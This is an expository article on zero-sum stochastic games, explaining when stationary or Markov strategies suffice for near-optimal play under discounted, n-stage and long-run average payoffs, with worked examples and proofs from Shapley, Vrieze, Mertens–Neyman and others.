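# Stationary, Markov and memory-based strategies in stochastic games: which games can be played near-optimally without memory

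## What is a stochastic game, and what does it mean to play one without memory?

A stochastic game is played in stages, and at each stage the game is in one of a set of states. The players choose their actions simultaneously, and these actions and the current state determine the stage's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman mention applications to radio networks, submarine warfare and the question of how cooperation can arise in nature.

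Such a game is difficult because an action that gives a high payoff now may lead to a state with low payoffs later, and an opponent with opposite interests will try to bring that about. A player may in principle let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far. In many games, though, a player who looks only at the current state can do as well as one who remembers everything, or come as close as he likes. In other games, a player who forgets the past can secure nothing. Telling the two kinds of game apart requires exact definitions of the game, of memory and of doing well.

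### The model

Most of the theory concerns games between two players with opposed interests, with finitely many states and actions. Hansen and colleagues write such a game as (Z, I, J, r, p). Z is the set of states, and I and J are the sets of actions available to player 1 and player 2. The payoff function r gives the amount r(z, i, j) that player 2 pays player 1 when they choose actions i and j in state z. The transition function p gives the probability distribution over Z from which the next state is then drawn.

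Play starts in a state z₁ that both players know. At stage t, both see the current state zₜ, then player 1 picks an action iₜ and player 2 picks an action jₜ, each without knowing the other's choice. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount rₜ = r(zₜ, iₜ, jₜ), the next state zₜ₊₁ is drawn at random, and both players learn the actions and the new state. Player 1 wants the payments to be large and player 2 wants them to be small. The game is called zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

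Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, analyse an example with only two states. In state 1, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs and moves:

| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, stay in state 1 | 1, move to state 2 |
| Bottom | 1, stay in state 1 | 0, stay in state 1 |

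In state 2 neither player has a choice, player 2 pays 1 at every stage, and play never leaves. A state that play never leaves is an absorbing state, and a game in which all states but one are absorbing is an absorbing game. Player 2 wants to play Left against Top and Right against Bottom, since he then pays nothing. But if he plays Right and player 1 has chosen Top, he pays 1 at that stage and at every later stage.

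If the players met in state 1 for a single stage, they would be playing a matrix game, in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they cross. A player may pick with certainty, which is a pure action, or at random with probabilities he chooses, which is a mixed action. Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that every finite matrix A has a value, val(A), and Thuijsman's *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games* begins with this result. Player 1 has a mixed action that earns him at least val(A) on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that holds the average to at most val(A) whatever player 1 does. The four payoffs in state 1 form a matrix with value 1/2, which each player can secure by tossing a fair coin. Over many stages, state 1 has a much higher value for player 1 because he can threaten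 to send play to state 2.

### Strategies with and without memory

By stage t the players have seen a history z₁, i₁, j₁, z₂, …, zₜ, which consists of the past states and actions and the current state. In its most general form, a strategy is a rule that assigns a mixed action to every possible history. A player could instead choose a complete plan at random before play begins, but Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that the two ways of randomizing are equivalent by a theorem of Kuhn.

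In a Markov strategy, the mixed action depends only on the current state and the stage number. In a stationary strategy, it depends only on the current state. In the two-state game, a stationary strategy of player 1 is a single number x, the probability of playing Top in state 1. A Markov strategy is a list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, with one probability for each stage. With a strategy that uses the whole history, player 1 can also react to player 2, for example by playing Top more often after a run of Rights.

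Between remembering nothing and remembering everything there is room for limited memory, which Hansen and colleagues define through a memory state, a summary of the past that the player carries from stage to stage. Two functions make up a memory-based strategy:

- The action-choice function gives the probabilities of the action iₜ, and depends only on the stage number t, the current state zₜ and the memory state mₜ.
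- The memory-update function gives the probabilities of the next memory state mₜ₊₁, and depends only on t, mₜ, the actions iₜ and jₜ, and the new state zₜ₊₁.

The player never consults the history itself, so he can't use anything that mₜ leaves out. A simple memory of this kind is a tally of how often player 2 has chosen Left. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 after each Left, and has n possible values by stage n. A player could also store the full history in his memory state, but then the number of memory states grows exponentially with n.

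Both functions may use the stage number, which amounts to giving the player a clock. If neither does, the strategy is clock-independent. A player with a single memory state has nothing to update, and his action depends only on t and zₜ, so his strategy is a Markov strategy. If it is also clock-independent, it is a stationary strategy. "Memoryless" therefore covers both Markov and stationary strategies, which differ only in whether they may use the clock. Without a clock, a player has to use his memory to count stages, and exact counting takes a new memory state at every stage.

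It also matters whether the opponent can see the memory state. Memory is public if he can and private if he cannot. A good strategy has to work even against an opponent who knows it and sees every action and every state of the game. If the memory update involves no chance, as with the tally of Lefts, this opponent can keep the same tally himself, so the memory is public. To keep it private, the player must update it at random, for example by adding 1 only when a secret coin toss lands heads. Hansen and colleagues note that each backup copy of a computer system running a private-memory strategy makes the system less safe, since an adversary needs to read only one copy, while backups of a public memory make the system more robust.

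### Three ways to score a play

A play of the game produces an endless stream of payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, …, and the players need a rule that turns the stream into one number. The discounted payoff is

λr₁ + λ(1−λ)r₂ + λ(1−λ)²r₃ + … = Σₜ λ(1−λ)ᵗ⁻¹rₜ.

The discount rate λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the present stage, and the weights on all stages add up to 1. With λ = 0.01, the first hundred stages carry about 63 percent of the weight. Players with λ near 0 are patient. Some authors, including Thuijsman, write the same formula with a discount factor β = 1−λ, so their patient players have β near 1.

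The n-stage payoff is the plain average of the first n payoffs,

r̄ₙ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n,

in a game whose length n both players know in advance.

The long-run average payoff is the limit of r̄ₙ as n grows, but this limit may not exist. If blocks of payoff 1 alternate with blocks of payoff 0, and each block is much longer than all earlier ones combined, r̄ₙ swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Game theorists therefore use the limit inferior of r̄ₙ, roughly the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, or the limit superior, roughly the highest such level.

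When chance plays a part, we must also choose whether to take the expectation before or after the limit. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman gives an example with a single player who chooses to earn 1 or 0 at each stage. He flips a fair coin at the start to decide which of two opposite schedules to follow, each with ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s. From the second stage on, the expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage, so the limit inferior of the expected average is 1/2. But in every play the average keeps falling back towards 0, so the expected limit inferior of the average is 0.

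Long-run averages are easier to handle when both players use stationary strategies, because the state then follows a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from z to z′ depends on z but not on earlier play. If player 1 plays action i in state z with probability α(z, i), and player 2 plays j with probability β(z, j), this probability is the sum of α(z, i)·β(z, j)·p(z′ | z, i, j) over all pairs of actions. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, divides the states of the chain into ergodic classes, the smallest sets of states that play never leaves once inside, and transient states, which play eventually leaves for good. All states in one ergodic class have the same long-run average. From a transient state, the expected average is the mean of the class averages, weighted by the probability that play ends up in each class.

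Tiny changes of strategy can alter the ergodic classes. In the two-state game, let player 1 play Top with probability x and player 2 play Right with probability y. If x and y are both positive, play eventually reaches state 2, which is then the only ergodic class, and the long-run average from state 1 is 1, however small x and y are. If x or y is 0, play never leaves state 1, which becomes an ergodic class, and the average is the expected stage payoff, which is 1−y when x = 0 and 1−x when y = 0. So when player 2 always plays Right, raising x from zero to one in a million lifts the long-run average from 0 to 1. Such jumps cause much of the difficulty with the long-run average. They don't occur with the discounted payoff, which for a fixed λ varies continuously with the players' probabilities.

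### The value of a stochastic game

The value of a stochastic game extends val(A) to many stages. A game that starts in state z has the value v(z) if, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that secures him at least v(z)−ε whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds him to at most v(z)+ε whatever player 1 does. Under the long-run average, each player must meet the stricter criterion, so player 1's guarantee applies to the expected limit inferior of the average payoff and player 2's to the expected limit superior. A strategy that secures the value up to ε is ε-optimal, and one that secures it exactly is optimal. A player's guarantee must hold even against opponents who use the full history, whether or not his own strategy uses memory.

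A strategy of player 1 is uniformly ε-optimal if there is a number N such that, in every n-stage game with n at least N, it guarantees an expected average payoff of at least v(z)−ε against every strategy of player 2. The same strategy must work for every such n, so it suits a player who knows that the game will be long but not how long.

Gillette introduced the long-run average payoff in 1957, and for more than twenty years nobody knew whether every finite game has a value under it. Mertens and Neyman (1981), in *Stochastic games*, proved that every one does if players may use all strategies, including those that remember the past. Their short note *Stochastic games have a value* (1982) states the full result, that for every ε each player has a single strategy that is both ε-optimal for the long-run average and uniformly ε-optimal. The note also mentions a weaker result, found independently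 by Monash, in which the game length N after which the guarantee applies may depend on the opponent's strategy. This falls short of uniform ε-optimality because a player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy can't tell how large N must be.

Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that the value of the discounted game converges as λ goes to 0, and that the value of the n-stage game converges to the same number as n grows. That number is also the value of the game with the long-run average payoff.

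### Replying to a stationary strategy

The study of memoryless play relies heavily on one lemma. If a player commits to a stationary strategy and the opponent knows it, the opponent has a best reply that is pure and stationary, meaning that it uses one fixed action in each state. The lemma holds for both the discounted payoff and the long-run average payoff.

A player who commits to a stationary strategy behaves like part of the environment. If player 2 does so, averaging over his mixed action in each state leaves payoffs and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and on player 1's action. Player 1 then faces a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with a single player. Hordijk, Vrieze and Wanrooij (1976), in *Semi-Markov strategies in stochastic games*, a report that became a journal article in 1983, proved that player 1 can replace any reply with one that depends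 only on the stage, the current state and the starting state, without changing the expected payoff at any stage. The new reply chooses each action with the probability that the old reply would choose it, given the starting state and that play is in the current state at that stage. By induction on the stage, every combination of a state and a pair of actions then has the same probability as before, so the expected payoffs are also the same.

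Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, then proves the lemma using the classical result that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal pure stationary strategy. Neyman proves this result for patient players using an argument of Blackwell's. For each discount rate λ, some pure stationary strategy is optimal, and there are only finitely many such strategies. The discounted payoff of each is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, and two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of λ. So one pure stationary strategy must be optimal for every λ close enough to 0, and that strategy is also optimal for the long-run average.

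The lemma fails for n-stage games. If player 1 plays Bottom most of the time in a long n-stage version of the two-state game, player 2 does best to play Left early on and Right at the very end, when the threat of state 2 no longer matters. This best reply depends on the stage.

For the long-run average, the lemma reduces testing a stationary strategy to a finite check. If player 2 has k actions in each of m states, he has kᵐ pure stationary strategies, and a stationary strategy of player 1 secures the lowest payoff he gets against any of them. In the two-state game, player 2 has only two such strategies, always Left and always Right. If player 1 plays Top with a probability x above 0, he gets 1−x against Left and 1 against Right, so he secures 1−x. With x = 0.01, for example, he secures 0.99. With x = 0 he secures 0, because player 2 then plays Right forever. No payoff in the game exceeds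 1, so the value is 1, and player 1 can get as close to it as he likes with a stationary strategy but cannot reach it with one.

### Why near-optimal play is the right standard

In some games no strategy of any kind reaches the value, however much memory it uses. Renault gives an example with one state that is not absorbing:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, stay | 1 for ever |
| Bottom | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |

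Player 1 can secure 1−ε by playing Bottom with probability ε at every stage. If player 2 keeps playing Left, Bottom eventually comes up and player 1 earns 1 for ever. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 earns 1 for ever with probability 1−ε. The value is therefore 1. But player 1 cannot secure exactly 1, as Flesch and colleagues show for the same game with its columns exchanged. Against any strategy, player 2 can play Left as long as the strategy prescribes Top with certainty, and Right at the first stage where Bottom has positive probability. Player 1 then either plays Top for ever and earns 0 at every stage, or ends up with 0 for ever with positive probability. Renault shows that the discounted game has value 1/(1+√λ), which is about 0.91 for λ = 0.01 and approaches 1 only as λ tends to 0.

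A single player facing a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal strategy. With two players, an optimal strategy may not exist, but ε-optimal strategies always do, by the theorem of Mertens and Neyman. Since sometimes no strategy is optimal, even with memory, it makes sense to require only ε-optimality of memoryless strategies. The fair test is whether a player has, for every ε above 0, an ε-optimal strategy that is stationary, or one that is Markov if the player also has a clock.

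Every ε-optimal stationary strategy is also uniformly ε-optimal, according to a 1978 result of Bewley and Kohlberg that Flesch and colleagues cite. The two-state game shows why one might expect this. Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 0.01. Each time player 2 plays Right, player 1 loses less than 1, and play has a 1-in-100 chance of moving to state 2. Player 2 can therefore play Right at most 100 times on average before play moves, so player 1 loses at most 100 in total on average, however long the game is. Over 10,000 stages that is 0.01 per stage, and he still averages at least 0.98.

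### What a player gains by doing without memory

Strategies that use the full history are hard to write down. A game with two states and two actions for each player can have about 268 million different histories by stage ten, and a general strategy needs a rule for each. A stationary strategy needs only two rules, one per state, which apply at every stage. Vrieze gives this as the main reason to prefer stationary strategies where they are good enough. A Markov strategy needs a rule for each state at each stage, though a short formula in the stage number is often enough to specify them.

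Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2001) find in *Stationary Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* that stationary strategies give better guarantees than strategies with finite recall, which look back over only a fixed number of recent stages. Stationary strategies also do better than pure strategies, even pure ones that use the whole history. The ability to randomise, which stationary strategies have, therefore matters at least as much as memory in these games.

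The remaining advantage of playing without memory is that a player need not observe his opponent's past actions. Vrieze points out that an ε-optimal stationary strategy remains ε-optimal in a version of the game where the players see only the current state at each stage. This is not guaranteed for a strategy that reacts to the opponent's moves, because in that version the player may never learn what those moves were.

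## Why are stationary strategies enough under discounting, and for patient players in irreducible games?

Shapley proved in 1953 that both players have optimal stationary strategies in every finite game with a discounted payoff. His proof uses two facts. The first is that the rest of the game looks the same each time play returns to a state, so a plan that was optimal there once is optimal there again. This also holds for the long-run average, where stationary strategies can fail, so it is not enough on its own. The second is that under discounting the future counts for only 1−λ of the total. As λ goes to 0, the second fact helps less and less, and extra conditions on the game have to replace it.

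### Shapley's theorem

Suppose the players have a guess w(z′) of what the rest of the game is worth from each state z′. In state z they then face a matrix game whose entry for actions i and j is

λ·r(z, i, j) + (1−λ)·Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·w(z′),

with the sum running over all next states z′. The first term is the weighted payoff now, and the second is the expected worth of the next state. The values of these matrix games, one per state, form a new guess. A correct guess v should come out unchanged, so it should satisfy, for every state z,

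v(z) = val[ λ·r(z, i, j) + (1−λ)·Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·v(z′) ].

Game theorists call this the Shapley equation. It combines von Neumann's matrix games with dynamic programming, which evaluates a choice by the value of the states it leads to.

The equation always has exactly one solution. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the entries of the corresponding matrices differ by at most (1−λ)d, because the payoff term is the same in both and the transition probabilities add up to 1. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than c, its value changes by at most c, since each player can keep the mixed action that was optimal before and lose at most c. The new guesses therefore differ by at most (1−λ)d, so the map is a contraction. By Banach's fixed point theorem, applying it repeatedly from any starting guess leads to the unique solution v. With λ = 0.01, 69 rounds at least halve the error.

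It remains to show that v is the value of the game and that a player reaches it by playing well in each state's matrix game separately. Let player 1 choose, for each state, a mixed action that is optimal in the matrix game built from v, and let him use it whenever that state comes up. Whatever has happened before stage t, and whatever player 2 does at stage t, the expected amount λrₜ + (1−λ)v(zₜ₊₁) is then at least v(zₜ). Player 1 can apply this at stage 1, then apply it again to v(z₂), and so on. After T stages he has

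E[ λr₁ + λ(1−λ)r₂ + … + λ(1−λ)ᵀ⁻¹r_T + (1−λ)ᵀ·v(z_{T+1}) ] ≥ v(z₁).

The last term shrinks to 0 as T grows, and the other terms add up to the discounted payoff. So player 1 secures v(z₁) with a stationary strategy, even against an opponent who uses the full history. By the same argument with the inequality reversed, player 2 can keep player 1's payoff from exceeding v(z₁).

Shapley's model was slightly more general. As Vrieze describes it, the game stops with some positive probability in every state and for every pair of actions, and the players add up the payoffs until then. Discounting is the special case in which the game stops with probability λ after every stage, apart from a constant factor λ in the payoffs. When the stopping probability varies, the largest probability of continuing replaces 1−λ as the contraction factor.

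### A game of matching

A small game shows how the equation works. In state 1 the players choose at the same time, with these payoffs and moves:

| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, move to state 2 | 0, stay in state 1 |
| Bottom | 0, stay in state 1 | 1, move to state 2 |

In state 2 neither player has a choice, player 2 pays nothing, and play returns to state 1. Player 1 wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and player 2 wants to avoid a match. After each match, play passes through state 2, so player 1 earns nothing for one stage.

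The Shapley equation for state 2 is v(2) = (1−λ)v(1). In state 1, both matching entries are λ + (1−λ)v(2) and both mismatching entries are (1−λ)v(1). A matrix with one number on the diagonal and another off it has the mean of the two as its value, and each player secures this mean by choosing his actions with probability 1/2 each. Hence

2v(1) = λ + (1−λ)²v(1) + (1−λ)v(1).

Collecting terms gives λ(3−λ)v(1) = λ, so v(1) = 1/(3−λ) and v(2) = (1−λ)/(3−λ). With λ = 0.01 these are about 0.334 and 0.331. The half-and-half strategy is optimal for every λ, and both values approach 1/3 as λ goes to 0.

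### When the players know the last stage

In a game of n stages, the players can reason backwards from the end. Let Vₘ(z) be the expected total payoff under optimal play with m stages left, starting in state z, and set V₀(z) = 0. With m stages left, the players face the matrix game

Vₘ(z) = val[ r(z, i, j) + Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·Vₘ₋₁(z′) ].

Renault gives the argument for one extra stage. Player 1 can play optimally in this matrix game now and then follow an optimal strategy for the remaining m−1 stages, which guarantees him Vₘ(z). Player 2 can hold him to the same amount in the same way. So both players have optimal strategies in which the mixed action depends only on the state and the number of stages left. Since they know n, they can work out how many stages are left from the stage number, so these are Markov strategies.

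In the matching game, the matrix in state 1 has the same symmetric form at every stage, so half-and-half is optimal throughout and the players don't need to know the stage. In the two-state game of the first section, by contrast, Top against Right moves play for ever to state 2, which pays 1, so with m stages left it is worth m in total. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, he does equally well against Left and Right when x = 1/(m + 1 − Vₘ₋₁(1)). This gives 1/2 at the last stage, 2/5 with two stages left and about 0.34 with three, so no single x is right for all three stages. Moving to state 2 is worth more when more stages remain, so a smaller probability of Top is enough to deter player 2 from playing Right.

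Markov strategies are also enough for weights other than the discounted and n-stage ones. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, considers any stage weights that add up to 1 and never increase over time. For each fixed set of these weights, a finite zero-sum game has optimal Markov strategies. A player who doesn't know the weights exactly may need memory, because one strategy has to do well for a whole range of weights.

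### What survives as λ goes to 0

A discounted game has optimal stationary strategies for every λ, so the limit of these strategies as λ goes to 0 is a natural candidate for patient players. Whether it works depends on how discounted payoffs behave in the limit, and Vrieze settles this with a limit theorem.

Suppose the two players use stationary strategies that change with λ and converge to a limit pair. Start in state z, and let T(z, z′) be the expected total discounted weight of the stages that play spends in z′. These weights add up to 1 over all z′, and the discounted payoff is the average of the expected stage payoffs under them. A stage spent in z′ is either the first stage, which has weight λ, or it follows a stage spent in some state z″ and has 1−λ times that stage's weight. With P(z″, z′) for the probability of moving from z″ to z′, this gives

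T(z, z′) = λ·[z = z′] + (1−λ)·Σ T(z, z″)·P(z″, z′),

where the bracket is 1 if z and z′ are the same state and 0 otherwise. As λ goes to 0 the first term disappears. The limiting weights then form a distribution over states that one more move under the limit pair leaves unchanged. In a Markov chain, each ergodic class has exactly one such distribution, and all others are mixtures of these. The discounted payoffs therefore converge, whenever they converge at all, to a mixture of the long-run average payoffs of the ergodic classes of the limit pair.

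The theorem doesn't fix the proportions of the mixture, and they can differ considerably from the probabilities that play under the limit pair ends up in each class. The two-state game shows how badly the limit strategy can do. By its Shapley equation, player 1's optimal probability of Top is √λ/(1+√λ) and the value from state 1 is 1/(1+√λ). These are 1/11 and 10/11 for λ = 0.01, and 1/101 and 100/101 for λ = 0.0001. As λ goes to 0, the value approaches 1, but player 1's strategy approaches never playing Top, which secures him nothing.

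Suppose player 2 plays Right at every stage against the discounted strategy. With λ = 0.0001, play reaches state 2 after 101 stages on average, while the weight of the discounted payoff is spread over about 10,000 stages. Nearly all of the weight therefore falls on state 2, and in the limit all of it does. But under the limit strategy itself, state 1 is its own ergodic class, so play that starts there stays there and the average payoff is 0. Vrieze quotes a theorem of Schweitzer that rules out such a jump whenever the limit pair has the same ergodic classes as the pairs that converge to it. In the two-state game, player 1 can recover the loss by playing Top with a small fixed probability, but in Gillette's Big Match no stationary strategy can recover it.

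### Irreducible and unichain games

The difficulty disappears if the limit pair can have only one ergodic class, because that class then gets all the weight in the payoff. A game is irreducible if every pair of stationary strategies makes all states one ergodic class, and unichain if every pair leaves exactly one ergodic class, possibly with transient states as well. Every irreducible game is unichain. In both kinds of game, when the players' stationary strategies converge as λ goes to 0, their discounted payoffs converge to the long-run average payoff of the limit pair.

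Vrieze proves that the limit strategies are optimal as follows. For each λ in a sequence going to 0, take optimal stationary strategies αλ and βλ for the discounted game. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, some subsequence of these pairs converges to a pair (α, β). Against any fixed stationary strategy of player 2, αλ secures at least the discounted value, so by the limit theorem α secures at least the limit of these values in the long-run average. Player 2 has a stationary best reply to any stationary strategy, as the first section showed, so α secures this amount against every strategy of player 2. In the same way, β holds player 1 to at most this amount. Both strategies are therefore exactly optimal, which is not possible in the two-state game. The value is also the same from every starting state, since play always ends up in the same ergodic class with the same average payoff.

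In the matching game the limit strategy is half-and-half again. Play then moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/2 and always returns at the next stage, so it spends two thirds of the stages in state 1 and one third in state 2. The expected payoff is 1/2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the long-run average is 1/3, equal to the limit of 1/(3−λ). If either player plays half-and-half, the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither can improve on 1/3.

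This game is unichain but not irreducible. If player 1 always plays Top and player 2 always plays Right, play never leaves state 1, so state 2 is not in the ergodic class. Since state 2 always leads back to state 1, no pair of strategies can create a second class. When the probability of a match is m, the long-run average payoff is m/(1+m), which falls continuously to 0 as m does, even though the ergodic class shrinks from two states to one at m = 0.

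Irreducibility excludes irreversible choices. Whatever the players do in one state, play can return to it later, so a mistake lowers their total payoff by a limited amount, and its effect on the long-run average vanishes. In a unichain game, play may leave some states for good, but the players can never choose between two separate sets of states in which to stay forever. Suppose one pair of stationary strategies kept play forever in a set C, and another pair kept it in a disjoint set D. Following the first pair in C and the second in D would then produce two ergodic classes, which the unichain property rules out. The two-state game fails the test because a single choice of Top against Right fixes all later payoffs. Either property can be checked using only pairs of pure stationary strategies, since randomizing only adds possible transitions to the chain.

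In a unichain game, early play does not change the long-run average a player can guarantee, so a player can also pursue short-term aims first and long-term aims later. Vrieze considers a payoff that gives weight δ to the discounted payoff and 1−δ to the long-run average. The value is the same weighted average of the discounted value and the long-run average value. A player gets within any ε > 0 of it by playing a discounted-optimal strategy for the first N stages, with N large enough, and an average-optimal strategy afterwards. This strategy is Markov because it depends on the stage number.

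Gillette stated in 1957 that both players have optimal stationary strategies in irreducible games. According to Vrieze's monograph, Liggett and Lippman pointed out in 1969 that his argument relied on an incorrect extension of a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood. Hoffman and Karp had already reached the result in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), using what Rogers describes in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games* (1969) as a linear programming approach. Rogers himself weakened irreducibility to the unichain condition for games in which the players' interests need not be opposed.

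### Games with the same value from every state

If players accept ε-optimal strategies, they can do without the unichain condition as long as the value is the same from every state. Let player 1 use his optimal strategy for some small λ in the game with the long-run average payoff, and let player 2 use any stationary strategy. Write vλ for the discounted value. In every state, player 1's strategy ensures that

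vλ(z) ≤ λ·(expected payoff in z) + (1−λ)·(expected vλ of the next state).

We now average both sides over an endless play. The long-run average of vλ over current states equals its average over next states, since the two sequences differ only by a one-stage shift. If m is this common average, the inequality becomes m ≤ λ·(long-run average payoff) + (1−λ)m, so the long-run average payoff is at least m. Player 1 therefore secures at least the smallest vλ(z). If the long-run value is the same from every state, every vλ(z) approaches it as λ goes to 0, so for small λ the discounted-optimal strategy is ε-optimal for the long-run average. The same argument works for player 2.

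The two-state game has value 1 from both states, so the result applies to it. In that game player 1 can take λ as small as he likes but can't use the limit as λ goes to 0, whereas in a unichain game he can use the limit too.

### Finding the strategies

When λ goes to 0 in the matching game, the two discounted values approach the same number, and their difference divided by λ tends to −1/3. That ratio is the lasting disadvantage, in total payoff, of starting in state 2 rather than state 1. Both quantities appear in an equation that involves no λ:

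v(z) + g = val[ r(z, i, j) + Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·v(z′) ] for every z.

Here g is the value per stage and v(z) measures the total advantage of starting in state z. The equations still hold if we add the same constant to every v(z), so we can set v(1) = 0. In the matching game, the equation for state 2 then gives v(2) = −g, and the equation for state 1 gives g = (1 + v(2))/2. The solution is g = 1/3 and v(2) = −1/3.

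Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, notes that in a game with the same value from every state, both players have optimal stationary strategies exactly when this equation has a solution. Optimal play in the matrix games on the right-hand side then gives these strategies. For the two-state game, the equation has no solution. State 2 forces g to be 1, and after subtracting v(1) everywhere, the matrix in state 1 has entries 0 and d in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, for some number d. Its value would have to be 1, but it is always less than 1, since it equals d/(1+d) when d is positive and 0 otherwise.

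The algorithm of Hoffman and Karp solves the equation by improving player 2's strategy in rounds:

1. Start with any numbers v(z), with v(1) = 0.
2. In each state, let player 2 choose an optimal mixed action in the matrix game built from the current v.
3. Fix these actions as a stationary strategy and find player 1's best reply to it. This is a Markov decision process, and its solution gives a new g and a new v with v(1) = 0.
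4. Return to step 2 with the new v.

In the matching game the worst starting guess is v(2) = −1. All four entries in state 1 are then 0, so every action of player 2 counts as optimal, and he may choose Left with certainty. Player 1's best reply is to match every time, so play alternates between the two states and player 1 earns 1/2 per stage. This gives g = 1/2 and v(2) = −1/2. With the new v, the only optimal action in state 1 is to mix half-and-half, and the next round gives the solution, g = 1/3 and v(2) = −1/3. Federgruen notes that the method converges when every pair of pure stationary strategies puts all states in one ergodic class. The method works in the matching game even though the game doesn't meet this condition.

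Each round of this algorithm requires solving a system of equations with at least as many unknowns as there are states. For unichain games, Federgruen proposes a method that needs less computation. It calculates the n-stage totals Vₙ(z) by backward induction and records how much each extra stage adds in each state. The value always lies between the smallest and largest of these additions across states. In the matching game, a fifth stage adds 0.344 to the total from state 1 and 0.3125 to the total from state 2, and the value, 1/3, lies between them. The optimal actions in the matrix games at a given step form stationary strategies that secure the value to within the gap between that step's two bounds.

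If play can cycle, the additions may keep oscillating, so Federgruen first modifies the game so that at every stage the state stays where it is with some fixed probability and otherwise moves as before. This slows all states by the same factor, so every pair of stationary strategies keeps its long-run average payoff, and the two bounds then converge to the value.

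## Why can games of perfect information be played well with neither memory nor chance?

In irreducible and unichain games, patient players do well without memory because they cannot choose which of several separate sets of states to stay in for ever. Games of perfect information allow such choices, but in every state only one player has more than one action, and that player knows everything that has happened so far. Computer scientists call these games turn-based, though the players need not alternate.

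In every finite game of perfect information, both players have pure stationary strategies that are optimal for the long-run average payoff. A player using such a strategy needs no memory, clock or randomization. Each player has a single strategy of this kind that secures the value exactly, not just up to ε, from every starting state.

In the matching game of the last section, a player randomises so that his opponent cannot prepare for his action. With perfect information he has no need to, because the opponent has no choice to make at that moment and sees the action before his next choice. It is less obvious that a player needs no memory, since he might profit from reacting to what his opponent did earlier. The proof rules this out using the discounted game.

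### A game with three states

The following game has an irreversible choice in state 2.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | Go | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | Back | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | player 2 | End | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | nobody | | 3 | 3 |

Each player has two pure stationary strategies, which makes four pairs:

| Pair | Discounted, from state 1 | Discounted, from state 2 | Average, from state 1 | Average, from state 2 |
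|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, Back | 1 | 1+3λ | 1 | 1 |
| Stay, End | 1 | 3(1−λ) | 1 | 3 |
| Go, Back | 4(1−λ)/(2−λ) | 4/(2−λ) | 2 | 2 |
| Go, End | 3(1−λ)² | 3(1−λ) | 3 | 3 |

When λ is above about 0.42, the optimal pair is Stay and End, because player 1 is too impatient to give up a stage's payoff. Between about 0.24 and 0.42 it is Go and End, because player 2 would rather pay nothing now and 3 later than 4 now. Below 0.24 it is Go and Back, however small λ becomes. Go and Back is also optimal for the long-run average. Its payoff is 2, whereas player 1 would get only 1 by switching to Stay and player 2 would pay 3 by switching to End.

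### The proof

In a state where only player 1 chooses, the matrix in the Shapley equation has a single column, and its value is its largest entry. Where only player 2 chooses, it has a single row, and its value is the smallest entry. In the example the equations are

v(1) = max[ λ + (1−λ)v(1), (1−λ)v(2) ] and v(2) = min[ 4λ + (1−λ)v(1), 3(1−λ) ].

Every state therefore has an optimal pure action, so for every λ the discounted game has an optimal pair of pure stationary strategies. There are only finitely many such pairs, so at least one is optimal for values of λ arbitrarily close to 0.

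To show that one pair is optimal for all small λ, we compare the payoffs of different pairs. For a fixed pair, the discounted payoffs from the different states solve a system of linear equations, one per state, with coefficients linear in λ. By Cramer's rule, each payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, as in the table. As in Blackwell's argument for a single player, two different ratios are equal at only finitely many values of λ. Since there are finitely many payoffs, their order stays the same for all λ between 0 and some λ₀ > 0.

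Let (α, β) be a pair that is optimal for one λ below λ₀. At that λ, neither player can do better by switching to another pure stationary strategy while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Because payoffs don't change order below λ₀, this is true for every λ below λ₀. A player always has a pure stationary best reply to a stationary strategy, so (α, β) is optimal against all strategies for every such λ.

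Now let λ go to 0. For a fixed stationary pair, the discounted payoff converges to the long-run average payoff, because the pair determines a single Markov chain whose ergodic classes don't depend on λ. Taking the limit preserves weak inequalities between payoffs, so neither player gains in the long-run average by switching from (α, β) to another pure stationary strategy. The best-reply lemma also holds for the long-run average, so neither player gains by switching to any other strategy, and both α and β are optimal.

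In the example λ₀ is easy to find from the table. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, give a bound for any game with n states whose payoffs and probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most M. An optimal pure stationary strategy for the discounted game is optimal for the long-run average whenever λ is at most

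1/((n!)²·2²ⁿ⁺³·M^(2n²)).

In the example, where n = 3 and M = 4, the bound is less than 10⁻¹⁵, although any λ below 0.24 would work. The bound is still useful because a number this small can be written with few digits relative to the size of the game. Solving a single discounted game therefore gives optimal strategies for the long-run average.

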